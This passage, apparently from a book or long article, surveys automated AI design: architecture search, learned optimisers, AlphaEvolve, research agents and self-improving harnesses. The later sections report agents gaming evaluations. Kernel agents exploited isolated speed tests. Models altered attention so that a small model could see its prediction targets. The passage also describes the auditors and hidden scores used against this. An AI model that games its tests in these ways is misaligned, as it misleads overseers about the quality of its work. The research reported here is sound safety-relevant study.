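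The search alternates between adjusting the scores to lower the validation loss and adjusting the weights to lower the training loss. Liu and colleagues estimate the effect of retraining from a single training step, rather than retraining the network for each change in the scores. This estimate is usually rough, but in the toy case above, with a step size of 0.5, it is exact. When the search ends, the program keeps only the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

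Keeping the two sets of data apart mattered. When Liu and colleagues optimised the scores and the weights together on all the data, the error was 4.16 percent with one procedure and 3.56 percent with another. Both results were worse than random search, which reached 3.29 percent by picking the best of 24 random designs.

The table compares these results on CIFAR-10. The search compute excludes the final training. The figures come from different teams, so small differences mean little.

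| Method | How it searched | Search cost (GPU-days) | Parameters (millions) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | Designed by people | – | 26 | 2.31 |
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning, whole network | About 11,200 | 37.4 | 3.65 |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning, cells | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2.65 |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution, cells | 3,150 | 2.8 | 2.55 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with weight sharing | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
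| DARTS | Gradient descent on a mixture | 4 | 3.3 | 2.76 |
| Li and Talwalkar | Random search with weight sharing | 2.7 | 4.3 | 2.85 |

Weight sharing cut the computation needed to search for cells by a factor of several hundred or more, with little loss of accuracy. All the cell searches in the table found networks much smaller than PyramidNet, which is an advantage on a phone.

For EfficientNet, which Google published in 2019, a search found a small network and people then devised a rule for enlarging it. The search therefore only had to train small networks. Each step up multiplies the depth by about 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15. Computation grows in proportion to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so each step roughly doubles it (1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9).

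### Random search comes close

The last row of the table casts doubt on the advantage of the more elaborate methods. Li and Talwalkar ran random search on the same search space as DARTS, with a similar amount of computing. Random search reached an error of 2.85 percent, compared with 2.78 percent for their own run of DARTS. On the language task, random search did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against a published 55.7.

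Li and Talwalkar's repeat runs were weaker. Random search averaged 2.92 percent over six runs on the picture task, and a second run on the language task gave 56.5. DARTS therefore probably has a small advantage, but a much smaller one than earlier papers had suggested. Those papers had compared their methods with between one and 24 random designs, whereas Li and Talwalkar's random search with early stopping tried more than 700 on the picture task.

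They also found that short training runs could rank designs wrongly. Among the designs from four runs of DARTS, the one that looked best after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600, and the one that ended up best had been third.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five sets of pictures. They measured each method's percentage improvement over the average random design from its own search space:

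improvement = 100 × (accuracy of found designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs.

In 13 of the 40 comparisons the improvement was negative. The largest gain was 2.87 percent, and most were below 1 percent.

Yang and colleagues drew 214 random designs from the DARTS space and trained them all fully. The worst classified 96.18 percent of images correctly and the best 97.56 percent. The average was 97.03 percent with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the published DARTS result of 97.24 percent is less than one standard deviation above that average. Replacing the available operations with a deliberately poor set lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points, whereas changing how the networks were trained changed it by over 3 points.

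Chance also had a large influence. Each of 32 designs was trained twice with nothing changed but the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random details. The two resulting rankings disagreed on about a quarter of all pairs of designs. When most designs in a space are nearly equal, a search that tests each one once mostly picks those that happened to get a favourable seed.

People had evidently done most of the design work before the search began, by choosing a space in which almost every architecture works. They had also devised the training methods. This criticism applies mainly to searches that use little compute in carefully prepared spaces, because Yang and colleagues only tested methods that took less than four GPU-days. Zoph and Le's trained controller had clearly beaten random search in their less refined space for recurrent cells.

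A few designs found by automated search remain in use, such as EfficientNet, which the main software libraries for image recognition still include. But a group of mostly Google researchers designed the most important architecture of the period, the transformer, by hand. They published it in 2017, and it is now the basis of large language models. The search spaces described here could not have produced it, however long the search, because none of them included attention, its central operation. They included filters and pooling for images, and additions, multiplications and simple functions for recurrent cells.

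### Searching for the learning rule

The outer level can also search for the rule that trains the network, which is a form of meta-learning. In the inner loop, a rule trains a network on some task. In the outer loop, the program changes the rule so that networks trained with it end up with a lower loss. If f is the rule, each step of the inner loop is

w(new) = w(old) − f(gradient, history),

where the gradient is the slope of the loss and the history is whatever the rule remembers from earlier steps. In plain gradient descent, f is just the learning rate times the gradient, so choosing a learning rate is the simplest possible search for a rule. Researchers call a rule of this kind an optimiser. The usual choice is Adam, which people designed. It keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

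Transfer is a more serious problem for learning rules than for single networks. An architecture can be useful even if it suits only one task, but a learning rule is worth searching for only if it works on new tasks, preferably much larger ones.

Google's VeLO is the largest attempt to use a neural network as the learning rule f. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it on tasks covering many kinds of small network, from image classifiers to transformers. They report that its settings need no tuning and that it usually beats a variant of Adam given a thousand tuning trials on each problem. On half the tasks in their test suite, it trained networks at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on 14 percent it was more than 16 times as fast.

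Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one of Google's AI chips. An independent re-test, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), notes that users have to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will take. In the re-test, VeLO did not lower the training loss faster than its competitors on a standard set of optimiser benchmarks. So even with that much training, the large speed-ups in the developers' own test suite did not carry over reliably.

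### AutoML-Zero: evolving the whole algorithm

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) wanted to remove as much human design from the search space as they could. Each candidate was a program with three parts, which set up the memory, made predictions and learned from each example. The available instructions were 65 mathematical operations, most of them taught by the end of high school. The programs started empty, and an evolutionary algorithm inserted, deleted and altered instructions.

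Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even after Real and colleagues had restricted the operations and fixed the program length, random search found about one acceptable program in 10 million for fitting a straight-line relationship, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. Evolution was about five times as efficient, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. In the DARTS space, by contrast, nearly every candidate is good and the search method hardly matters.

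One of their experiments shows how the choice of training tasks affects the result. They generated the data with a small "teacher" network and again restricted the operations. With only one such task, evolution produced a program with the teacher's weights written into it. Hard-coding the weights no longer worked across 100 tasks with different weights, and evolution instead produced a program that learned them by gradient descent through both layers, a technique that took people decades to develop.

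In the main experiment, each task was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, for example cats from trucks. Real and colleagues used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and held back the other 9 for choosing among the results. They compressed each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, so that each processor core could test thousands of programs per second.

They then tested the best program on full-size pictures it had not seen, and on three other picture collections. They compared it with an ordinary two-layer network trained by gradient descent, which they tuned with as much computing as they had used to find and tune the evolved program.

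| Test | Evolved program (% correct) | Two-layer network (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06 | 82.22 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12 | 85.14 |
| ImageNet, reduced size | 80.78 | 78.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60 | 98.21 |

The gains carried over to every dataset, which is good evidence of transfer between small image tasks. The program had also rediscovered several existing techniques, such as adding noise to the input and averaging the weights over the course of training.

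But a two-layer network was a weak baseline by 2020. The search space could not express convolution (sliding filters across an image) or several other techniques that the best networks relied on. Its programs also processed one example at a time, which ruled out methods that work on batches. Before a program could run on new tasks, a person sometimes had to read it and work out which line was acting as, say, the learning rate.

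### Lion: from 20-minute tests to large models

Three years later, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave up some of that generality to get a useful result. They searched only for the optimiser and started from AdamW, a human-designed version of Adam. This starting point mattered, because a random search through 2 million programs found nothing close to AdamW.

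Each test trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing because the rest duplicated programs already tried. With repeats, the whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days. The models that Chen and colleagues cared about were over 10,000 times larger and took days to train on 512 newer chips.

This gap caused what they call meta-overfitting, in which the score on the small tasks kept rising while results on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. In half of their 50 runs, meta-overfitting started early in the search. They responded by testing promising programs on a series of larger tasks and keeping those that still did well. They also simplified the winning program, which contained an arcsine and other odd steps.

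The result, called Lion, is short enough to write out. For each weight w with gradient g and a running average m of past gradients, it computes

u = 0.9m + 0.1g
w(new) = w − η × (sign(u) + λw)
m(new) = 0.99m + 0.01g.

The sign is +1 or −1, and the λ term shrinks the weights slightly. If m is 0.02 and g is −0.1, then u is 0.008, and Lion lowers the weight by the full learning rate, just as it would if u were 8. Lion needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

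Chen and colleagues report that Lion raised the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 2 percent and cut the computing needed to train them by up to a factor of five on one large collection. For diffusion models, it cut computing by up to a factor of 2.3. Lion performed about as well as Adam or better on language models, but the difference was not statistically significant on some large collections of text and captioned pictures. Google also uses Lion to train the production model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements.

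Lion is probably the strongest case in this line of work, since it went from tiny tests to commercial use. However, a 2025 review, *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers*, notes that Lion's all-or-nothing sign function can keep some models from converging, and describes a version that smooths it. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates. This gives some support to the idea behind Lion, although the search tested its candidates on runs of only 500 steps.

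### A rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rules are more complicated than optimisers because they also determine what a program should predict while it learns. AlphaGo's value network, for instance, predicted who would win, a target that people had chosen. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) left this choice to the outer loop as well, and the search found an alternative to a value prediction. Although the rule was learned only in toy environments, it could train programs to play Atari video games at a respectable level.

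*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), by several of the same researchers, describes a much larger version. The learning rule was a neural network that took in each game-playing program's actions, predictions and rewards, and produced targets for the program to move towards. The outer loop calculated how a small change in the rule would affect the programs' later rewards, and adjusted the rule accordingly.

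The resulting rule beat every existing rule on the standard Atari benchmark, but the search had developed it on the same 57 games. Its results on benchmarks not used in the search are better evidence. On one of these, ProcGen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, the rule outperformed several of the best hand-designed methods.

According to *GREMLIN* (2026), finding the best rule took about 600 million steps of play per game, or 34.2 billion in all. *GREMLIN* followed the same procedure with 224.8 million steps in total, about 150 times fewer, on environments described by short lists of numbers instead of pictures. People still supplied the games, the structure of the rule and the method of the outer loop.

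### Generating tasks in bulk

A learning rule may need many varied tasks to transfer well. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a program that generates such tasks. It is meant for agents that write new algorithms as code, and the researchers also propose using it to train those agents.

A short configuration file defines each DiscoGen task. It names a field, such as image classification, and lists the modules the agent may rewrite, for instance the loss or the optimiser. It also lists the datasets the agent can experiment on and the datasets for the final test, which the agent never sees. In one example, the agent has to invent a loss and a network for reinforcement learning. It can experiment in two environments, and DiscoGen then tests the result in two others.

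For a field with m modules, d datasets and b versions of the underlying code, the number of tasks is

6 × b × (2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

The 6 is the product of three ways of scoring and two starting points, as the agent begins with either empty modules or standard ones. The agent must be able to change at least one of the m modules, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 combinations. Each dataset is used for experiments, used for the final test or left out, and the last factor counts the arrangements with at least one dataset for experiments and at least one for the test. With three modules, four datasets and one version of the code, there are 6 × 7 × 50 = 2,100 tasks. The total over all fields is about 100 billion, whereas the five older collections that Goldie and colleagues list have between 7 and 75 tasks each.

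The tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because many differ only in which datasets they use. People also chose the fields, wrote the starting code and divided it into modules. The hidden datasets are the more important improvement. Most older collections test an algorithm on the same dataset the agent used to develop it, so they can't detect an algorithm that works only on that dataset.

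Goldie and colleagues found that algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones the agent had experimented with. They also used DiscoGen to tune an agent's written instructions, and instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks worked better, including in fields left out of the tuning. The outer search can thus find good designs within the space people give it, but whether those designs work elsewhere depends strongly on the range of training tasks.

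## Language models that rewrite and test AI code

Architecture searches can only combine parts that people have listed in advance. A language model can write programs that use operations nobody listed, and it can draw on the published research and code in its training text.

The same background knowledge makes the results harder to interpret. AutoML-Zero started from empty programs, so it clearly found gradient descent by searching. But a language model may suggest a technique because its training text described it.

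### The loop, from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's FunSearch, which appeared in 2023, set the pattern for most of the systems in this section. Its loop has six steps:

1. The search program picks a few earlier candidates from a database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt and asks a language model for a changed version.
3. It runs the new version.
4. An evaluator scores the result.
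5. The database stores the new version with its score.
6. The search program returns to step 1.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, because the language model supplies the variation and the evaluator determines what survives. A person usually writes the evaluator.

In FunSearch, people wrote most of the program, and the model rewrote a single function. One task was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension such that no three lie on a line. The function gave each point a priority, and the rest of the program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The score was the number of points chosen. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A computer can check exactly whether any three points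 in a set lie on a line, so an invalid set could not be counted as a success.

AlphaEvolve, its successor, can change whole codebases. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system uses two of the company's Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a more powerful one for deeper suggestions. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and improved on it 20 percent of the time.

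Google also used AlphaEvolve on the code that trains Gemini. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in one kernel, a short program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. The kernel became 23 percent faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19 percent less time, so it must originally have accounted for about 5 percent of training time. No speedup of this kernel could have cut training time by more than that.

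AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5 percent. A scheduling rule it discovered for Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system now regularly helps design Google's AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

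These are the companies' own figures, but the Google gains are plausible because the tests were good. A faster kernel has to give the same answer as the old one, and a computer can time both. Because the answers had to stay the same, the new kernels shortened Gemini's training without changing what the model learned, so they are little evidence about harder design decisions.

### Five-minute experiments and a speed test

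Karpathy released a much smaller version of the loop, called autoresearch, in March 2026. The agent can edit only one file, which contains the architecture, optimiser and training loop of a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, and the agent keeps the edit if the validation loss falls. Because the training time is fixed, an edit can help by making the model learn more from each example or by letting it train on more examples.

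Karpathy reported that in two days the agent tried about 700 changes to code he had already tuned by hand, and that around 20 of them helped. For example, it added a missing scaling factor in the attention layers and improved the settings of the Adam optimiser, the weight decay schedule and the starting weights. Together, the helpful changes cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by about 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

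Most of these changes are close to ordinary tuning, and an agent that is free to rewrite everything may still mostly adjust numbers. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which autoresearch's edits behaved like a search over settings and did worse than two older programs built for that kind of search.

Anthropic gives its models the narrower task of making code that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. The company reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. They suggest a large improvement in a year, but the human estimate covers only a 4-times speed-up, so it doesn't show how much faster an expert could make the code in a week. The task also has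 a very clear score, because the code must do the same training and only its running time may change.

### Ten training algorithms to improve

Chi and colleagues tested whether agents can improve how a model learns, as well as how fast or how long it trains. Their benchmark contains ten research repositories. Eight each have a different kind of training algorithm, and the other two have methods for combining or shrinking already trained models. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to read the code, change it and test its ideas on a proxy that needs less compute. The researchers keep only the code, run it from the start for up to 12 hours, and score the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent never had access to. The baseline is the repository's original code, run and scored the same way.

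The ten measures have different units, so the researchers convert them to one scale. The original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. If b is the original result, o is the perfect result and x is an improved one, then

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (o − b).

One task is to remove weights from a language model while keeping its perplexity low. The original method left a perplexity of 53.4, and one agent reached 16.2. For perplexity, the formula uses logarithms, which are 3.98 and 2.79 here and would be 0 for a perfect model. The agent therefore closed 30 percent of the gap between the original method and a perfect model, and scored 0.37.

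Chi and colleagues tested six models at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent made the algorithm worse or left no usable model.

The low averages look worse than they are because the top of the scale is unattainable. A perplexity of 1 would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. The benchmark also has no human scores, so we don't know whether a researcher would have done better in the same four hours. The 124 failures are more informative because the agent could have matched the baseline each time by changing nothing.

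### Specialist agents and published papers

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), Ning, Li and colleagues gave agents more time and let them learn from a shared record of earlier attempts, including crashes and near misses. Each agent specialised in an area such as architecture, optimisation or data, and read the record before proposing a change. The agents ran 1,197 trials across three tasks, and no person chose proposals or repaired failures during the search. Only 45 of the trials produced an improvement that the system kept.

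| Task | Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, a very small language model | Bits needed per byte of text (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% |
| NanoChat, a small language model | Score on a set of language tests (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | Seconds to reach 96% accuracy (lower is better) | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% |

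The starting points explain much of the difference between these gains. Parameter Golf began from the best public entry in a competition, where people had already found most of the easy improvements. NanoChat began from a standard recipe that used the hardware poorly. One agent noticed that the attention layers were running on a slow kernel and moved them to a faster one. Other agents then used the time saved to train on more text, which produced the largest single jump in the score. This sequence depended on the shared record, which let the specialist agents build on each other's improvements.

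The final figures came from the same evaluators that guided the search, so part of the smaller gains may be due to luck. Some of the saving on CIFAR-10 came from skipping checks that the training code ran only for logging.

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers many more problems. Its eight agents take a published AI paper, find its code and data, get the code running, reproduce the main result and then try to beat it. The system beat the published method for 105 papers, by nearly 10 percent on average, and took about five hours per paper. The team had first filtered the papers for available code and affordable experiments. Getting unfamiliar research code to run is slow work for people, so automating that step is useful regardless of the improvements.

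The 10 percent is harder to interpret because it averages measures that are not comparable. Researchers also usually stop tuning once their method beats its rivals, so another five hours of work on the same benchmark might often improve the score without any better idea behind it.

### Tuning, recombination and new methods

The papers differ in where they draw the line between tuning and deeper changes. Chi and colleagues used a separate language model to classify each submission's code changes. Training length, hyperparameters, the choice of saved model and the number of trainable parameters counted as changes to the run, while the loss, the source of feedback, the update rule and the data counted as changes to how the model learns. Of the 263 submissions that the language model could classify, 141 changed only the run. These scored 0.126 on average, compared with 0.226 for the other 122.

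Agents changed how the model being trained learns in 8 percent of submissions at the lowest reasoning effort setting and 64 percent at the highest. Agents using stronger models also made such changes more often, so the difference in scores may partly reflect which model the agent used rather than the kind of change it made.

An agent can change the learning algorithm by applying a known technique. In one task, the original code used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve board puzzles. The agents with perfect scores instead generated many boards, worked out the best move at every step, and trained the model to copy those moves. One of them used DAgger, a published method in which the model plays and a solver corrects it. In the task of removing weights, the original procedure involved no training, and an agent added a step that retrained the whole model afterwards. Both changes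 were sensible, but the second required more computing than the original procedure.

Ning and colleagues counted 157 trials, or 13 percent, that an architecture specialist proposed or that changed the architecture. They treat this as a lower limit on the share of structural changes. They say their agents combined and transferred known techniques, and that none proposed anything as new as the transformer. AutoSOTA's developers present case studies that go beyond tuning, but we can't estimate from selected cases how often this happens.

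The best candidate for a new method is an algorithm AlphaEvolve found for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of an algorithm from 1969 requires. AlphaEvolve found it by redesigning a search procedure that used gradient descent, changing the optimiser, the starting weights and the loss over 15 rounds of edits. This redesign was a kind of AI design, although the new result was an algorithm for arithmetic.

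On this evidence, agents can tune well and recombine known methods, sometimes with large gains where the starting code was weak. These experiments do not show that agents can develop new learning methods.

It can also be unclear which change caused a gain, because most submissions contain several. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans ablations to find out. Suppose the agent adds a new way of representing the data and a new loss that needs this representation. The loss would fail if tested alone, and the representation alone might show no gain. The agent therefore compares the representation alone with the representation plus the loss. On 36 tasks, DAGLoop averaged 0.646, compared with 0.583 for another agent using the same language model.

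### Agents that edit their own code

The code around a language model, often called a harness, affects what an agent can do. The harness determines which files and results the model sees, which attempt it works on next and how it checks its answers. Since a harness is a program, an agent can try to improve it.

An earlier, theoretical version of the idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never practical. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing.

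*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The system keeps an archive of agents and chooses which ones to modify next, so a version with a mediocre score can still lead to a better one. It raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20 to 50 percent. People set the rules for choosing agents and maintaining the archive, and the system could not change them. A later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that proposes its changes.

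The Darwin Gödel Machine was meant to get better at programming. AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the same idea to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner agent, which then works on tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. Every version gets the same budget, so it can't score higher just by using more resources. The system adopts a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the inner agent cannot see.

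In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which the system adopted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. Choosing the best of 100 versions inflates the winner's score, so the researchers also tested it on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The winner matched or beat the production agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. Two other full runs also made progress, but adopted only two and four rewrites.

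Some of the changes were familiar engineering. The first version put its entire history into every prompt. The final version used a short summary instead, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more money for experiments.

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine both keep the underlying language model fixed. In AIDE², the outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout, and the inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash. A better harness makes fuller use of a model's ability but doesn't improve the model itself, so the loop is narrower than the one Good had in mind.

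Even within that limit, a self-reinforcing loop would require the improved agent to be better at making further improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by comparing an improved agent with the production agent in the outer role, with three runs each. The final averages were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent did about as well but showed no sign that the gains would accelerate, though three runs each were too few to detect a small difference.

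### Three ways for the search to go wrong

Reward hacking is a problem for these agents, as it is for image generators. Srikanth and colleagues measured it by asking agents to speed up GPU kernels that were tested in isolation, then running each kernel in a real training program to see whether the gain survived. The first version of AIDE² exploited the isolated test in 55 percent of 38 cases, and the final version did so in 32 percent.

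AIDE²'s main safeguard is that it decides whether to keep a rewrite using a score the agent does not see. An agent that exploits the visible score gains nothing if the hidden score does not improve. Exploitation of the test fell from 21 cases to 12, but the sample is small and the researchers did not identify which rewrites caused the drop. The final agent still exploited the test nearly a third of the time.

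Other systems inspect the work directly. In *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a separate auditor reads each solution and discards it if the score came from exploiting the test. The auditor also checks that the code implements the idea it is meant to test, because otherwise the system would draw the wrong conclusion from the result. AutoSOTA has a supervising agent that checks whether test data has leaked or experimental rules have been broken. Ning and colleagues kept timing and scoring outside the code that agents could edit, so an agent could not fake a result by printing a better number.

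A search can also overfit the validation data without any trick. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and a search tests them on the same 30 questions. The best one will typically score around 67 percent by chance. It is no better than the others, but the search will choose it, and later edits may build on features that only happened to suit those 30 questions.

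*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves the prompts, or instructions, given to other language models. On small sets of mathematics and programming tasks, the prompt with the highest validation score was sometimes not the best on new test data. The agent was therefore shown only the total validation score, not the individual answers, which made it harder to tailor a prompt to particular questions. At the end, it chose a prompt based on the whole history of the search. On the programming tasks, its prompts solved 53 percent of the test problems, compared with 42 percent for an established method. The two methods also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much these precautions contributed.

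The remaining problem is that a search can settle on one idea too early. In the work of Ning and colleagues, a single general-purpose agent spent 35 of its 200 trials on one group of similar ideas, and 32 of those crashed before training began. To measure variety, the researchers grouped similar proposals and calculated the effective number of ideas,

exp(−Σ p log p),

where p is the share of proposals in each group. Four equally common ideas give 4. If one of them takes up 70 percent of the proposals and the others 10 percent each, the result is about 2.6.

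They compared four ways of organising the agents on Parameter Golf, with 200 trials each. All four started from 1.0810 bits per byte.

| Organisation | Effective number of ideas | Improvements | Final bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with a shared record | 135 | 16 | 1.0731 |
| One general agent | 62 | 14 | 1.0754 |
| Ten identical general agents | 41 | 10 | 1.0745 |
| Ten specialists without a shared record | 122 | 3 | 1.0774 |

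Adding identical agents did not add variety, because they received the same instructions and proposed similar ideas. Agents with different specialities proposed more varied ideas, but the specialists without a shared record found only three improvements. They did not know that the current best version was already close to the time limit, and 62 percent of their trials exceeded it. Variety helped only when the agents could also learn from earlier failures. Each organisation had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

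The first version of AIDE² always worked on the highest-scoring program, so almost every later program descended from one early draft. AIDE² arrived at its own remedy during the search. The final version has five broad strategies, such as a cautious edit or a complete rewrite, and usually chooses among them with a rule like the one in AlphaGo Zero's tree search. Every five steps, it also takes the best program so far and continues it under a different strategy.

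## Training a model on the results of AI research

AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and AIDE² collect better programs without changing the language model that proposes them. Reinforcement learning can change the model, making it more likely to propose the kinds of idea that scored well. This is the most literal form of the claim that AI design can be directly optimised, because the training optimises the model that proposes the designs.

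*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) tested both search and reinforcement learning on the same two research problems. Chapter 4 of the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) covers the same work and reduces a research problem to two functions. One gives the model the existing code, and the other takes an idea and returns a number. Both methods aim to raise that number.

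### One training step

In the language task, the model has to improve the code that trains a small language model of 124 million parameters. The goal is the lowest possible validation loss within 25 minutes on eight GPUs. In the mathematics task, it has to improve a method for training a larger model to solve math problems, and the score is the larger model's best accuracy on validation problems.

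One step of reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. Qwen3-30B, an openly available language model, reads the existing code and writes a batch of ideas in ordinary English. A batch has 128 ideas in the language task and 256 in the mathematics task.
2. A code-writing model, which the training does not change, turns each idea into edits to the code.
3. A cluster of GPUs runs the edited code.
4. The result becomes the reward. This is the accuracy in the mathematics task and 1 divided by the validation loss in the language task. An idea whose code fails gets 0.
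5. Training compares the rewards within the batch and adjusts Qwen3-30B's parameters to make the better ideas more likely.

As in the training of image generators, the comparison measures each reward against the batch's average. Here is how it would treat a batch of four ideas in the language task, where the starting code has a loss of 3.255 and the lowest loss that search found is about 3.14.

| Idea | Loss | Reward | Reward after the comparison |
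|---|---|---|---|
| Code fails | – | 0 | −1.73 |
| Slightly harmful | 3.33 | 0.300 | +0.51 |
| No effect | 3.255 | 0.307 | +0.57 |
| As good as the best found | 3.14 | 0.318 | +0.65 |

Training would reinforce the excellent idea only slightly more than the useless one, and would even reinforce the harmful one, because all three did so much better than the failure.

This reward also takes much longer to obtain than the result of a game of Go. One batch in the language task takes about 25 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. The whole training run covered only about 8,700 ideas, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games.

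The reward is also noisier, because a good idea can fail when the model writing the code makes a mistake. In a separate test on the mathematics task, 84 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when the same model wrote the code, but only 42 percent did when GPT-5 wrote it. The reward is also sparse, because each idea gets a single number that does not show which part of it helped, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a target for every move.

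During early development, models several times changed the attention layers so that the small language model could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. To stop this from inflating the score, Si and colleagues locked the evaluation settings and made the small model predict one token at a time.

### The average idea improved, but the best did not

Si and colleagues used three stronger models for the search, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. In each round, the model combined earlier ideas that had beaten the starting code and also proposed new ones. The table shows the best results within ten rounds.

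| | Language task: minutes to reach a target loss | Mathematics task: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 35.9 | 48.0 |
| Best from search | 19.7 | 69.4 |
| Best from people | 2.1 | 68.8 |

The human result in the language task comes from a public speed competition, and the one in the mathematics task comes from students on a Stanford graduate course. Search matched the best student in mathematics, but its language result was more than nine times slower than the competition's leading entry. The best mathematics result from search came from removing two parts of the standard training method and carefully tuning the settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that result in the second round and did not improve on it. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

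Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of the language task. But the best reward in each round went up and down without a clear upward trend.

Even the improved averages are below what the starting code would score, 0.480 in the mathematics task and 0.307 in the language task. Since failures count as 0, the averages can rise without any better ideas. If every idea that ran in the language task only matched the starting code, an increase from 63 to 80 percent in the share of ideas that ran would account for the whole gain.

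The model's proposals fit this explanation. In the first round of the language task, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, modifying a normalisation layer and averaging the weights from different points in training. By the end, 119 of the 128 were. The model also reasoned for less time before answering. Ideas that followed long reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

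The reward makes this a sensible strategy. An idea as good as the best one found by search earns 0.318 if it runs, and an idea with no effect earns 0.307. The better idea has the higher expected reward only if its code runs more than about 96 percent of the time. A search does not have this problem, because it keeps its best result and a failed idea uses only computing time. A researcher would also usually accept many failures for one large improvement.

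Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier attempts, rewarding longer answers, and penalising similar ideas. None of these brought clear gains at first, so they stopped the runs early. A different training method might still work, since they tested only one standard method on one fairly small model. The search also used stronger models, so the experiments do not show whether search or training is better in general.

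They also don't show whether the training made Qwen3-30B a better researcher. It was trained and rewarded on one problem at a time. A model that had learned a general research skill would also propose better ideas for problems it had not trained on. Si and colleagues mention earlier work that applied reinforcement learning to machine learning engineering, but say those tasks depend heavily on tuning and preparing the input data, and less on developing algorithms.

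### Predicting which idea will work

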